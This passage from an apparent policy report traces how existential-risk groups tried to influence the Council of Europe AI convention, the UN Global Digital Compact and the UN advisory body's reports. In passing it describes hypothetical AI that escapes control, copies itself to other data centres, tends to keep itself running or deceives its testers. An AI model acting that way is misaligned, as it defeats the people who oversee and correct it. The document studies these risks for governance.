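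The research exemption applies, because the model is not available for use and the tests do not endanger anyone. The state therefore has no duty under the convention to make the company assess the risk. If the company gave the model access to the open internet, or asked a laboratory to produce what the model had designed, the testing could threaten people's lives and the exemption would end. Keeping such a model on badly protected servers may be just as dangerous, but the exception to the exemption covers "testing or similar activities", and storage is a poor fit for that phrase.

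Even if the exemption no longer applied, the state could choose its own measures for the company instead of the convention's rules. The clause on moratoria would be little help, since nobody is using the model yet. If an intelligence agency had trained the model, the state could exclude the whole project from the convention on national security grounds.

One duty still applies despite the research exemption. Under Article 25, states exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI with significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. A government that heard about the pathogen model would have a reason to warn others. But the convention does not oblige the company to tell the government, so the government may have nothing to share. CSER's proposal that governments should be able to track AI development would have at least partly addressed this gap.

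The convention's main protections therefore begin at release for the company's model. That is sensible for software that decides on welfare benefits, which harms nobody until an office starts using it, but it is too late for a model that someone could steal during development or that might act against its developers before release.

### HUDERIA and the meaning of "catastrophic"

A duty to weigh severity and probability is hard to apply without a method. In November 2024 the CAI adopted one called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The Council of Europe stresses that HUDERIA is not legally binding, so states can meet their obligations in other ways.

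HUDERIA has four parts. An assessor first looks for risk factors in the setting where an AI system will operate and decides whether a full assessment is worthwhile. The assessor then consults people whom the system could affect, rates the possible impacts, and plans how to prevent or reduce them. The ratings depend on how grave and how probable a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it could be reversed.

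Human extinction would get the worst possible rating on gravity, number of people affected and reversibility, so these criteria do not rule it out. Its probability would be harder to rate, because experts disagree about it by orders of magnitude and consulting the people affected by a system would not settle the matter. The method also starts with a particular system in a particular setting, which suits a hospital's triage software better than a general-purpose model that millions of people will use in ways nobody has listed. The Council of Europe's website advertises HUDERIA training for health and for local authorities, which suggests the kinds of use it has in mind.

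The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared an early version of the method for CAHAI. That version had four levels of gravity, with "catastrophic harm" as the highest. This level included harm to entire communities, to democratic society and to the biosphere, but also the loss of an individual's right to life and irreversible injury to a person. A single patient's death from a faulty diagnosis could therefore count as catastrophic.

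"Catastrophic" refers primarily to harm to persons, and only sometimes to harm on the scale that existential-risk organisations mean. This makes sense to human-rights lawyers, because a person who dies has lost everything that rights protect, whether or not others die too. But it puts one death and a million deaths at the same level of gravity, so the assessor has to record the difference under the number of people affected. The word's appearance in Council of Europe documents is therefore not in itself evidence of concern about humanity's survival.

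### Signatures, and the debate about agents

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* counts 16 countries and the EU as signatories in the first year. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists later signatures by Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and, on 15 June 2026, Albania, bringing the total to at least 19 countries by mid-2026, plus the EU.

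Ratification has been slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted in favour (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. In June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification, which suggests that too few others had ratified.

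The CAI's mandate ended in 2025, and a Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies has taken over. The Council's Commissioner for Human Rights, who is independent of both committees, has addressed AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting on their own. *The Human Line* (2025), the Commissioner's summary of a two-day meeting with experts in May 2025, warns that fully autonomous AI with little or no oversight could have "profound adverse social consequences". It also calls human oversight paramount in military and security uses, which the convention largely leaves out.

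The summary also discusses artificial general intelligence, which it calls a vague term for human-like intelligence. It lists the most notable risks to human rights as loss of human control over the system, widespread AI-enabled hacking and concentration of power. These are similar to FLI's concerns, and CSER had raised hacking in 2021, when the secretariat set it aside on the grounds that it was already unlawful. Yet the same paragraph dismisses fears of extinction as a distraction from the real challenges, without explaining why losing control of such a system could not lead to extinction.

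The Commissioner's summary concludes that Europe's existing instruments are robust enough for any technology that could be classed as artificial general intelligence. This is hard to accept for the convention, which was not in force when the summary came out in October 2025 and, even in force, would largely not apply to a dangerous system still in development.

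## The Global Digital Compact: catastrophic risk written in the language of development

The Global Digital Compact is a set of political commitments on the internet, data and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the longer Pact for the Future. FLI and the Simon Institute both sent submissions in 2023, about a year before there was a draft. Neither mentioned extinction. They wrote about development, accountability and cooperation, and mostly asked for new institutions. The Compact does provide for a scientific panel on AI, as FLI had wanted, but so many others wanted one that FLI deserves little of the credit. Two UN documents produced during the process used the phrase "existential risks", one about AI and the other about the state of the world in general, but nothing links either use to the two submissions.

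### FLI's place at the UN

FLI and its fellow co-champions for AI, who included Finland and France, had already recommended an advisory body on AI under the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. FLI lists three purposes for this body: to help countries develop and use AI, to bring under-represented countries into global discussions, and to use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 goals on poverty, health, education and other subjects. These purposes do not include safety, though the body could still have taken up catastrophic risk. FLI later described the body as the Roadmap's own recommendation, so the idea may have come from the Secretary-General's staff.

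The Compact gave FLI another chance to make its case. The UN's technology envoy invited anyone to submit written contributions on principles and on commitments for governments, companies and others. According to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides from the UN's trade and development body, the call drew more than 400 contributions on behalf of over 6,000 entities. Another 5,000 people took part in meetings. With so many contributions, a single submission would have had to be very good or come from a very well-connected organisation to stand out.

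### FLI's submission and its letter calling for a pause

FLI's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (March 2023) sets out four principles: people who build or use AI should identify and mitigate its risks, put cooperation before profit and politics, share its benefits widely, and make AI systems loyal to their users. FLI used the phrase "sustainable development" more than a dozen times but never used "extinction", "catastrophe", "existential" or "loss of control".

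Some of its requests would still have helped against an existential risk. FLI wanted more money for AI safety research, which it said received far less than commercial deployment. It wanted AI laboratories to guard their systems against leaks, much as biological laboratories guard pathogens, and to have whistleblower programmes. It also asked for the advisory body from the Roadmap, where every state could discuss any question about AI, and for an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

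FLI suggested, in only one sentence, that the UN might later design an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, if the panel worked well. This was the most ambitious idea in the submission, since such an agency might one day inspect AI laboratories.

Two other proposals also link existential risk to development. One is the "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extreme and unexpected profits for the common good. FLI offered it to the UN as a way to pay for the Sustainable Development Goals. Profits that large are likely only if AI transforms much of the economy, an assumption also found in many arguments about existential risk.

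The loyalty principle is close to the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, but FLI gave more ordinary examples, such as a medical assistant that favours insurers over patients and a virtual assistant that steers users towards whoever has paid its developer. A perfectly loyal system could also help a user build a weapon, though FLI noted that a system might have to respect social rules too, such as human-rights law.

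FLI came closest to describing a catastrophe when it discussed weapons. It supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and pointed out that 67 UN members did not belong to the forum where states were discussing one. It added that the forum's remit restricted discussion of arms races, automated escalation, and autonomy in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

On 22 March FLI published a very different document, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. A week later Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, and by 5 May there were 27,565. The signatories included CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and The Future Society's president,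 Nicolas Miailhe.

The vocabularies differ less than one might expect. The main text of FLI's letter contains "loss of control" once and "catastrophic" once, the latter about other technologies that society has paused, such as human cloning. It never contains "extinction", and "existential" appears only in the footnotes and the signatories' affiliations. So FLI avoided the most alarming words even when writing for the public.

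But the letter asked whether people should create nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which describes an existential risk without using the term. The submission has nothing like it. FLI came closest when it complained there about "rapid and uncontrolled deployment", and it did not ask the UN to support a pause.

FLI had practical reasons to be more cautious with the UN. The envoy's office had asked about principles and commitments for a text that every government would have to accept, and a moratorium aimed mainly at American companies was unlikely to be included. The timing may also have mattered. Judging by the submission's footnotes, FLI was still working on it on 10 March, before the letter came out. Still, an official who read only the submission would not have known that FLI considered the danger urgent enough to stop training.

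### The Simon Institute's argument from common causes

The Simon Institute held three workshops and read the contributions others had sent by the end of January 2023, looking for a gap that its own could fill. Its contribution, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, covers foundation models, now usually called general-purpose AI models, and uses ChatGPT as its example.

Its argument begins with how developers make these models. They add computing power and adjust the model with human feedback rather than designing its abilities one by one, and new abilities appear that nobody can predict. Because the engineers cannot explain how the model reaches its conclusions, they cannot reliably align it with human values.

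The Institute then said that existing models already brought risks of bias, surveillance, misinformation, loss of privacy and inequality, and that if developers kept making models larger, AI might also undermine human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate people's minds. It traced all these problems to a lack of accountability among developers and a lack of good interpretability tools, meaning methods for finding out what happens inside a model. Its closing table listed bias and "self-preservation", an AI system's tendency to keep itself running, as risks with similar origins and solutions.

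The Institute proposed independent audits, public reporting of AI incidents, compatible safety standards and legal protection for whistleblowers. An international forum would coordinate the auditors, modelled on one that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for nuclear regulators. The Institute also borrowed the UN Development Programme's phrase "risk-informed development" and paired it with differential technological development, the idea that societies should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

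This was a clever way to approach the UN, and the argument is partly right. A tool that shows why a model turned down a loan application might also help show whether the model is deceiving its testers. A whistleblower law would protect both an engineer who reports discriminatory data and one who reports a failed safety test.

However, these problems do not all have the same causes. A government can run mass surveillance with a system that it fully understands and that works exactly as intended. Inequality has causes that no interpretability tool will address. Auditors also need different tests. To test for bias, they compare how a model treats different groups, whereas to test for dangerous abilities, they might ask it to plan a cyberattack. Drafters could therefore have accepted every recommendation and applied it only to present harms.

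The shared remedies also make influence harder to trace, since an audit clause in the final text could equally have come from a rights group.

### What 25 organisations proposed and what the summary kept

FLI also organised its own consultation and sent the result to the UN. The *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) gathered 41 people from 25 organisations, including the Simon Institute, The Future Society, the AI company DeepMind, the OECD and Chile's national AI centre. FLI's UN representative was one of the 41 participants.

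Participants answered a survey in early March, voted and commented on one another's proposals, and then discussed the results in a one-hour call. They contributed 224 ideas, including 93 principles and 63 commitments. The other 68 were presumably answers to two questions about the UN's role, which drew 34 responses each. FLI's staff sorted the proposals into groups, and participants cast 253 votes on the principles and 205 on the commitments. That is about three votes per proposal, so one or two people could have decided whether a proposal did well.

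FLI then condensed the principles into five: mitigating risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, transparency and explainability, accountability, fairness, and shared prosperity. Two annexes list the proposals that informed the summary, several of which concern very large-scale risks.

| Proposal in the annexes | What the summary has |
|---|---|
| Measure the capabilities of the most advanced systems, consider mandatory disclosure, and protect whistleblowers who report systems with "large-scale societal risks" | Developers should publish their systems' capabilities and let outsiders inspect them; nothing on whistleblowers or large-scale risks |
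| Set guardrails for research and development, where companies had no known shared safety protocol | Developers should follow the latest safety research and adopt practices that work |
| Recommend a general ban on launching nuclear weapons without human control | "Consideration" of such a ban |
| Guard against misuse, concentrated power and harmful interactions between AI systems | Risk analysis should cover individuals, groups and society |
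| Create an expert panel like the climate panel | Kept |
| No proposal listed | A footnote mentions that some writers want an atomic-energy-style agency for AI, perhaps with powers of enforcement |

The proposal on research was one of the most useful for addressing catastrophic risk because it would have covered the stage when a company has built a dangerous model but nobody outside can use it. The Council of Europe later largely exempted this stage from its convention. In the summary, the proposal became advice to developers.

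Such proposals seem more likely to have been lost in condensing than hidden on purpose, since FLI had every reason to keep them. Seven of the listed principles were about transparency and combined easily into one strong paragraph, but a proposal about nuclear launches had no similar ones to join. The Council of Europe's secretariat had condensed its questionnaire with much the same result.

The annexes are also selective, listing about 26 of the 93 principles and 24 of the 63 commitments. None of those listed mentions extinction or catastrophe, but participants may have raised either in the hundred or so proposals that FLI left out.

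FLI's loyalty principle is missing from both the summary and the annexes, but five of the listed commitments follow FLI's March submission almost word for word, including those on safety research, the advisory body and the expert panel. FLI had therefore written the proposal for a climate-style panel that the consultation supported, and other participants presumably voted for it. A UN official who read both documents could easily have counted the idea as two independent requests.

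Of the group's 34 responses about the Compact, 18 (52.9%) came from people who had not been aware of the process, even though they worked on AI governance for a living. FLI describes these respondents as institutions, but only 25 institutions took part, so the responses must have come from individuals. The same number did not plan to send their own submission. Some said they lacked the staff time or could not tell whether a submission would have any effect. An organisation missing from the UN's list of contributors may therefore not have heard of the Compact or not have thought a submission worth the effort.

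### From a fund for existential risks to a fund for development

The Secretary-General set out his own proposals in a policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact*, on 25 April 2023. He asked states to consider a fund for research and preparedness on "the existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution". He also proposed a joint research effort to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values, a minimum share of AI investment for governance and alignment, and a high-level advisory body on AI.

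The wording on existential risk is explicit, and the brief gives its source. The fund was recommended by the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, which the Secretary-General had appointed to advise him on international cooperation. The board's report (2023) has a chapter on governing current and emerging risks that cross borders. An existential-risk organisation may have persuaded the board to include AI, but the date of FLI's submission is not enough to show that the submission did so.

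The passages on alignment and research are closer to what FLI and the Simon Institute had asked for weeks earlier. By then, however, FLI's open letter had put the same ideas in the newspapers, so the Secretary-General's staff could have found them in many other sources.

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations. Their first text, the zero draft, is the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) reproduces the first revision, from May. Neither draft contains the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction". For the adopted text, the table uses extracts published online by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*) and by UNCTAD.

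| Subject | Policy brief, April 2023 | Zero draft, April 2024 | First revision, May 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fund for research and preparedness on existential risks from AI | Fund of $100 million for data, computing and training | The same fund, slightly reworded | Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for building AI capacity |
| Expert body | Advisory body | Scientific panel on AI, with reports every six months and "early warning" | Panel on AI and emerging technologies; no fixed interval and no early warning | Independent scientific panel on AI, to assess impacts, risks and opportunities |
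| Discussion | Left to the advisory body | Annual dialogue with experts, including those from AI safety institutes | Contact group of government experts | Global Dialogue with governments and all relevant stakeholders |
| Human control | AI "under accountable human control" | "Human-centric" design | "Effective human oversight" | "Robust human oversight" |

The row on money shows the largest change in purpose. The fund for existential risk and the fund for computers probably had separate origins, rather than one being converted into the other. But by April 2024 the drafters had dropped the first and were asking for $100 million for the second, to help poorer countries use AI for development. By September they were asking only for funding options.

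Both drafts mention "new risks for humanity", some of them still unknown. In the zero draft this phrase opened the chapter on AI, where a reader could have taken it to include extinction. The ambassadors moved it to the introduction in May, where it covers all emerging technologies. The next sentence is now about governing technology so that it puts "humans and their development at the centre". People could still cite the passage in support of concerns about extinction, but it is broad enough to cover unemployment too.

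The loss of early warning matters more in practice. A panel that reported twice a year and could raise an alarm in between would have been useful against a risk that might develop within months. The idea had supporters outside the existential-risk organisations. A paper from the South Centre (2024), an organisation of developing countries, called the panel timely because it would be a global early-warning system. But ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, complained that the zero draft set up non-governmental bodies such as the panel and recommended no forums for governments.

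The change came after several weeks of talks. According to IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, the first reading began on 12 April, with a meeting for outsiders on 24 April and further sessions on 2 and 3 May. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) dates the revision to 15 May. The revised text includes no explanation for the cut. Some governments may have disliked the idea of a panel that could issue warnings without asking them. There was also a reasonable practical objection, because thorough scientific assessments take time, and the climate panel needs several years for each major report.

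Human rights had a much more secure place in the drafts. Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) praised the ambassadors for treating rights as a principle that applied to every objective. Rights groups could use the negotiations to improve existing language, whereas anyone who wanted the Compact to address existential risk from AI would first have had to get the subject back into the text.

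The wording on human oversight is a weak functional trace. Robust oversight would help to prevent a loss of human control over AI, but the adopted Compact ties it to transparency, accountability and international law. UNESCO had already called for oversight in 2021, and the phrase applies as much to an automated benefits system as to an AI system that resists being switched off.

### Existential risks without AI

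The General Assembly adopted the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) and its annexes without a vote on 22 September 2024. The Pact's second paragraph warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". This is stronger than anything in the Compact's commitments on AI, but the text that governments had before them (2024) does not name AI as one of these risks. Technology appears in the next paragraph, which is about hope and says that advances in science, technology and innovation "could deliver a breakthrough" to a better future.

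An earlier draft, which The Youth Cafe's *Pact for the Future* reproduces, was less one-sided. It listed "the adverse impacts of technology" among the causes of suffering, right before a sentence about "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". It also said that advances in technology could bring a better future if people managed them properly. The adopted opening keeps the existential risks and the hopes for technology but drops the harm from technology and the condition about managing it.

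The Pact therefore expresses explicit concern about existential risk in general, but not about existential risk from AI. It is unclear whether the phrase came from an existential-risk organisation, because it was in the draft early on and UN leaders often use "existential" for climate change or inequality. The opening of the Pact offers little support for reading the Compact's AI measures as part of the response to these risks, though a diplomat could argue for that reading because governments adopted both texts in the same resolution.

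### Who wanted a scientific panel

The panel is the part of the Compact that FLI is most likely to have influenced. FLI asked for an expert panel in March 2023, and one appeared in the zero draft about a year later. But the Secretary-General's proposals on AI in April 2023 did not include a scientific panel, which suggests that FLI's submission had not persuaded his office by then.

The idea was also much older than FLI's proposal. In 2018 the governments of Canada and France announced an international panel on AI modelled on the climate panel, and their plan grew into the Global Partnership on AI. The UN's advisory body on AI then took up the idea, and the OECD's summary of that body's work lists an international scientific panel first among seven recommendations. The ambassadors had far more reason to listen to the UN's own advisers than to FLI, one of 400 contributors.

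The details give FLI's case little support. FLI wanted its panel to make recommendations on the most important AI problems, while the adopted Compact asks for assessments and omits the atomic-energy-style agency that might have followed. The Global Dialogue is closer to the forum FLI wanted, but FLI's forum would have discussed any question about AI, including weapons, while the zero draft limited the dialogue's work on safety standards to non-military AI. Neither the zero draft nor the May revision includes loyalty or the Windfall Clause, FLI's most unusual ideas.

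The panel's inclusion in the Compact is weak evidence that FLI's submission swayed the drafters, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that, before anyone saw the draft, there was a 10% chance that the submission would sway them on this point. A panel had an 80% chance of reaching the text if the submission swayed them, and perhaps a 70% chance if it didn't, because the idea had so many other supporters. Finding the panel in the Compact then raises the estimate from 10% to about 11%.

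FLI may have had more influence through people than through its submission. It had gained contacts in the UN and in two governments during its years as co-champion, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded CSER, sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel.

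## The UN advisory body's report: asking openly for a passage on extinction

CSER, FLI and the Simon Institute left the word "extinction" out of their comments to the Council of Europe and on the Global Digital Compact. But in 2024 seventeen researchers, most of them at the Global Priorities Institute, told the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI that advanced AI might cause human extinction. They asked the Body to discuss this at length in its final report and supplied a paragraph for it to use. The final report mentions extinction, but only as a fear that some people had expressed to the Body's members. It leaves out most of the researchers' other requests and gives the precautionary principle less prominence than the interim report did.

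### The Body and its interim report

The Secretary-General set up the Body in October 2023, three years after his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation proposed one. Its terms of reference provided for 38 members and a secretary, whom he would select from government nominations and a public call for candidates. The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. One of them was Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI.

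The terms of reference called for two reports. The first was to analyse options for governing AI internationally. The second could recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency, so the Body was free to consider one from the start, regardless of what outsiders wrote. Both reports reflect a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023. The body reported concern that AI might become "uncontrollable or uncontainable", and perhaps even an "existential threat to humanity". It added in brackets that people disagreed over whether and how to assess such threats. In a later chapter, it said it could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control". It also applied the precautionary principle to AI and listed "off-switches" among emergency measures that might take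 three years to set up.

The interim report therefore already had explicit wording on existential risk and loss of control before anyone could comment on it.

The comment form had six boxes, each limited to 3,000 characters, or a little under 500 words. The boxes followed the report's chapters, and the Body had numbered the report's paragraphs, so commenters could propose exact wording and say where it should go. The Body received more than 250 written submissions.

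### What the seventeen researchers wanted

The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* has twelve signatories from the institute, four from New York University, and one other, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his book on existential risk. According to the institute's page on the document, Bradford Saad wrote it with help from Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo. The signatories gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers.

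The researchers objected that the Body had mentioned existential risk only as something people were concerned about, and had then cast doubt on it by noting the debate over how to assess it. They argued that leading AI companies, international leaders and relevant experts already accepted that AI might cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They were right about the Body's tone, but experts do disagree, and the researchers acknowledged this in their proposed text.

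In their replacement paragraph, they wrote that many experts "believe that AI will pose an existential threat to humanity" in the coming decades. They compared the danger to pandemics, climate catastrophe and nuclear war, which governments prepare for without knowing how likely they are. They concluded that AI's existential risks might call for more caution than milder harms that are easier to remedy.

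The opening claim was the weakest part of the paragraph. "Will pose" sounds close to certain. The two sources cited were a paper by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists arguing that AI's risks need managing and an action plan that the US State Department had commissioned, and neither is a survey of experts. A drafter who wanted to avoid the subject could easily have rejected the sentence as overstated.

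As a fallback, the researchers also suggested that if the Body did not want to say more about existential risk, it could at least acknowledge that "extremely severe and difficult to remedy" outcomes require more caution. That acknowledgement would have been easier for the Body to accept, but much harder to trace to the researchers.

They wanted the report to include precaution among its guiding principles, and took the wording from the Rio Declaration, including its condition that preventive measures be cost-effective. This was sensible, since governments had already agreed to nearly the same sentence about the environment.

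However, "cost-effective" is hard to apply to extinction. An official planning a flood barrier can multiply the damage a flood would do by its probability. There is no agreed probability of extinction from AI, and the loss would be so large that almost any measure looks worthwhile at a probability of 1%, while many look wasteful at one in a billion. The proposed principle also offers no way to weigh the harm from too much caution, which the interim report had warned about, for example if privacy worries kept AI tutors from children who have no good school.

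The most practical requests concerned emergencies. The researchers proposed exercises in which governments and other organisations would act out a crisis, such as an AI system that starts cyberattacks and copies itself to other data centres. They also suggested that states promise in advance how they would respond if a developer crossed a threshold for a model's capability or for the amount of computation used to train it. The response might be a coordinated pause, a limit on deployment, or strict international oversight of supply chains and safety testing.

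Governments might find such a promise easier to agree to than an immediate moratorium, because they would give up little until someone crossed the threshold, and their rivals would have promised the same. They would still need a way to find out that a developer had crossed it.

Another request was likely to meet more resistance at the UN. The interim report had recommended the "responsible sharing" of open-source models, partly to help poorer countries build their own AI. The researchers asked the Body to drop this recommendation and warn about releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards or train it to do something dangerous, and the developer cannot take them back.

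They suggested giving people access to safe and beneficial services while keeping the weights private. That would spread some of the benefits, but a country that used a foreign company's service would still depend on the company, which could raise the price or withdraw access. Many governments were attracted to open models because they seemed to offer a way to avoid that dependence.

The last two boxes were mostly about AI systems that might have moral standing, meaning their interests would matter for their own sake. The researchers cited a survey in which only 9.69% of philosophers of mind ruled out consciousness in future AI systems, though the rest did not necessarily expect it. They asked for tests for signs of consciousness and wanted governance to consider the welfare of any system with a realistic chance of moral standing. They also proposed changing the principle that AI should be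 governed "by and for the benefit of all" to "for the benefit of all", because infants, animals and future people cannot take part in governing.

These requests may have made the submission less persuasive on extinction. A drafter sceptical of existential risk would have read about it alongside a proposal to protect the welfare of machines. The researchers pointed out that the two aims could conflict, since monitoring, restricting or deleting a dangerous AI system might wrong it if it had moral standing.

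### How each request fared

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, the same month governments adopted the Compact. For each of the researchers' main requests, the table compares the final report with the interim one.

| Request | Interim report | Final report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss existential risk directly and at length | Names it as a concern, with a reservation | Some people consulted feared "even extinction" | Explicit trace, but not of the passage requested |
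| Make precaution a guiding principle | Applies it to AI's risks in the main text | Names it in a footnote, among principles of environmental law | Absent |
| Use more caution for the most severe risks | Proposes a scale of risk for AI models | Says a stronger institution may be needed if risks become more serious | Functional trace of an older idea |
| Hold crisis exercises and plan ahead | Proposes a global emergency response | States would share serious incidents voluntarily; a possible later agency would coordinate emergencies | Absent |
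| Agree responses in advance at capability or compute thresholds | Asks what should trigger "red lines" | Lists possible triggers for a new institution, including uncontrollable AI | Explicit trace of loss of control; no advance commitments |
| Warn about open weights | Supports responsible sharing; says safety is still under debate | Supports "meaningful openness"; suggests discussing limits, "if any" | Warning absent |
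| Govern AI "for the benefit of all", including those who cannot take part | "By and for the benefit of all" | Unchanged | Absent |
| Consider the moral standing of AI systems | Nothing | Nothing | Absent |
| Hold special sessions on existential risk and on moral standing | Plans sessions on other subjects | Lists sessions on 15 subjects, including agriculture, gender and religion, but neither of these | Absent |

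The row on thresholds is the closest match. The Body's possible triggers for a stronger institution included the prospect of uncontrollable AI, systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it said did not yet exist. But the Body had already used the phrase "uncontrollable or uncontainable" in its interim report, where it also asked commenters about triggers. The final report omitted the researchers' more distinctive proposal that states should promise specific responses in advance.

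The Body moved away from what the researchers had asked for on extinction. The interim report's chapter on risks had included the existential threat, though with a qualification. The same chapter in the final report omits it and concentrates on who is vulnerable to AI and how. The final report mentions extinction in the summary and near the end, as one of the "extremes" that discussions of AI fall into, the opposite being a future of boundless benefits.

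The members wrote that they did not know which future was more likely and had focused on the near term, "based on science and grounded in fact". This wording suggests that longer-term risks have less science behind them. There is less evidence on those risks, but that is true of any danger that has not happened yet, and the researchers had asked for precaution for that reason.

The final report also leaves out the main argument for caution about open models. Its box on them notes that companies often cite safety when they keep details of their systems secret, but doesn't mention that people can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The box describes models offered only through an online interface as open-source, which confuses the two things the researchers wanted to separate.

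### A survey about the next eighteen months

The Body also had a survey of experts to draw on. In May 2024 the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries how worried they were about 14 kinds of harm over the next 18 months. The UN AI Advisory Body reports the share who were concerned or very concerned about each of these:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
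|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality, such as wealth and power in a few hands | 74% |
| Malicious use by groups other than states | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised people | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Unintended harm from AI (two questions) | Under 50% on each |

Loss of control would probably have come under unintended harm, the area that worried the experts least. That low ranking could have helped members who wanted the report to focus on disinformation, weapons and inequality.

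It is poor evidence about existential risk, though, because it covered only the period to November 2025. Someone who expected AI to become uncontrollable in 2035 could honestly have reported little concern. The sample was also not random, because the envoy's office invited people from its own and the Body's networks, then added others to improve regional balance.

### Why the Body did not propose an agency

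FLI had told the UN in 2023 that it might one day need an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Body considered the idea at length and decided not to recommend one for the time being. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Feedback on the interim report had also included the legal objection that states would first need to agree on treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce.

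The comparison with nuclear energy also had limits. States control much of the material needed to make nuclear weapons, which are expensive and hard to hide. AI is largely in private hands, and the Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. It instead proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

These were reasonable grounds for not creating an agency within a year, the period the Body had in mind. But the members also wrote that AI is so fast and opaque that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge. Governments can act in time on the prospect of uncontrollable AI only if someone notices it while a company is still developing the system. An agency with powers of inspection could notice it then, but under the Body's plan states would consider creating one only after the warning signs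 had appeared.

In the meantime, the scientific panel would monitor risks and could report on new ones at any time. This would help if companies or independent researchers published what they found, but the panel would have no power to make a company reveal a dangerous result. The interim report had at least mentioned arrangements with companies for access to information. The final report refers more loosely to companies sharing information.

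### What other commenters asked for

The final report gives the number of submissions but sums up the feedback by sector, in phrases such as "academic institutions" and "many stakeholders". It therefore doesn't show whether FLI, The Future Society or the Simon Institute commented on the interim report, or what any of them asked for.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which defends the freedom of civil society, had answered an earlier call for papers when the UN was creating the Body. ECNL's *Our vision for global AI governance* asks for risk assessments that cover the full range of human rights, funding for civil society to take part, and guidelines on what AI developers should disclose. *Responsible AI Governance*, by the academic network Responsible AI UK (2024), comments on the interim report itself. It asks for binding rules to supplement voluntary ones, more attention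 to AI's environmental harms, and a focus on marginalised people. Its executive summary does not mention extinction or loss of control.

Both asked the Body to go further in a direction it had already chosen. The interim report had made human-rights law part of a guiding principle and named human-rights impact assessments as good practice. According to the final report, that principle won the strongest support from every sector, and the Body concluded that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance". The seventeen researchers, by contrast, had to persuade it to expand on a sentence that some members may have accepted only because of the reservation in brackets.

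ECNL wanted an AI system's risk level to depend partly on how severe its impact is and whether that impact can be remedied. The researchers' fallback used almost the same two criteria to argue for more caution about extinction, so a sentence based on them could have come from either submission.

### Members and outside commenters

The Body's membership explains the passages on existential threat, rogue AI and precaution better than the comment form does, mainly because those passages were all in the interim report. Members or their staff must have written or approved them before the form existed. Outsiders could still have contributed through the earlier call for papers. The members had also studied the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where governments discussed catastrophic harm from advanced AI, so they did not need a fellow member to raise the subject.

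Members also had far more opportunity than the researchers to argue their case. By the UN AI Advisory Body's count, members held more than a hundred virtual discussions and three in-person plenary meetings. The researchers had six boxes for their comments, which they ended by offering to talk further.

At least three members of the Body were likely to support the wording on existential risk, though Tallinn is the obvious one to credit with it. In its summary, the final report links the word "extinction" to a short 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tallinn had signed the statement, as had two other members, the computer scientist Zeng Yi and James Manyika, a Google executive who co-chaired the Body. Having a co-chair among the signatories is enough to explain the report's brief mention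 of extinction.

Other members had different priorities or were less sure. In February 2024, while the members were asking for feedback, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist on the Body, published *Making AI work for everyone* with a colleague (Hall and Hawes, 2024). They wrote that even seasoned observers were surprised by how widely experts disagreed about how powerful AI could become, and when. The final report likewise treats extinction as one side of an unresolved disagreement. It could have taken a firmer position if it had needed only majority support. As it was, members who wanted that would have had to persuade colleagues who thought the question was still open.

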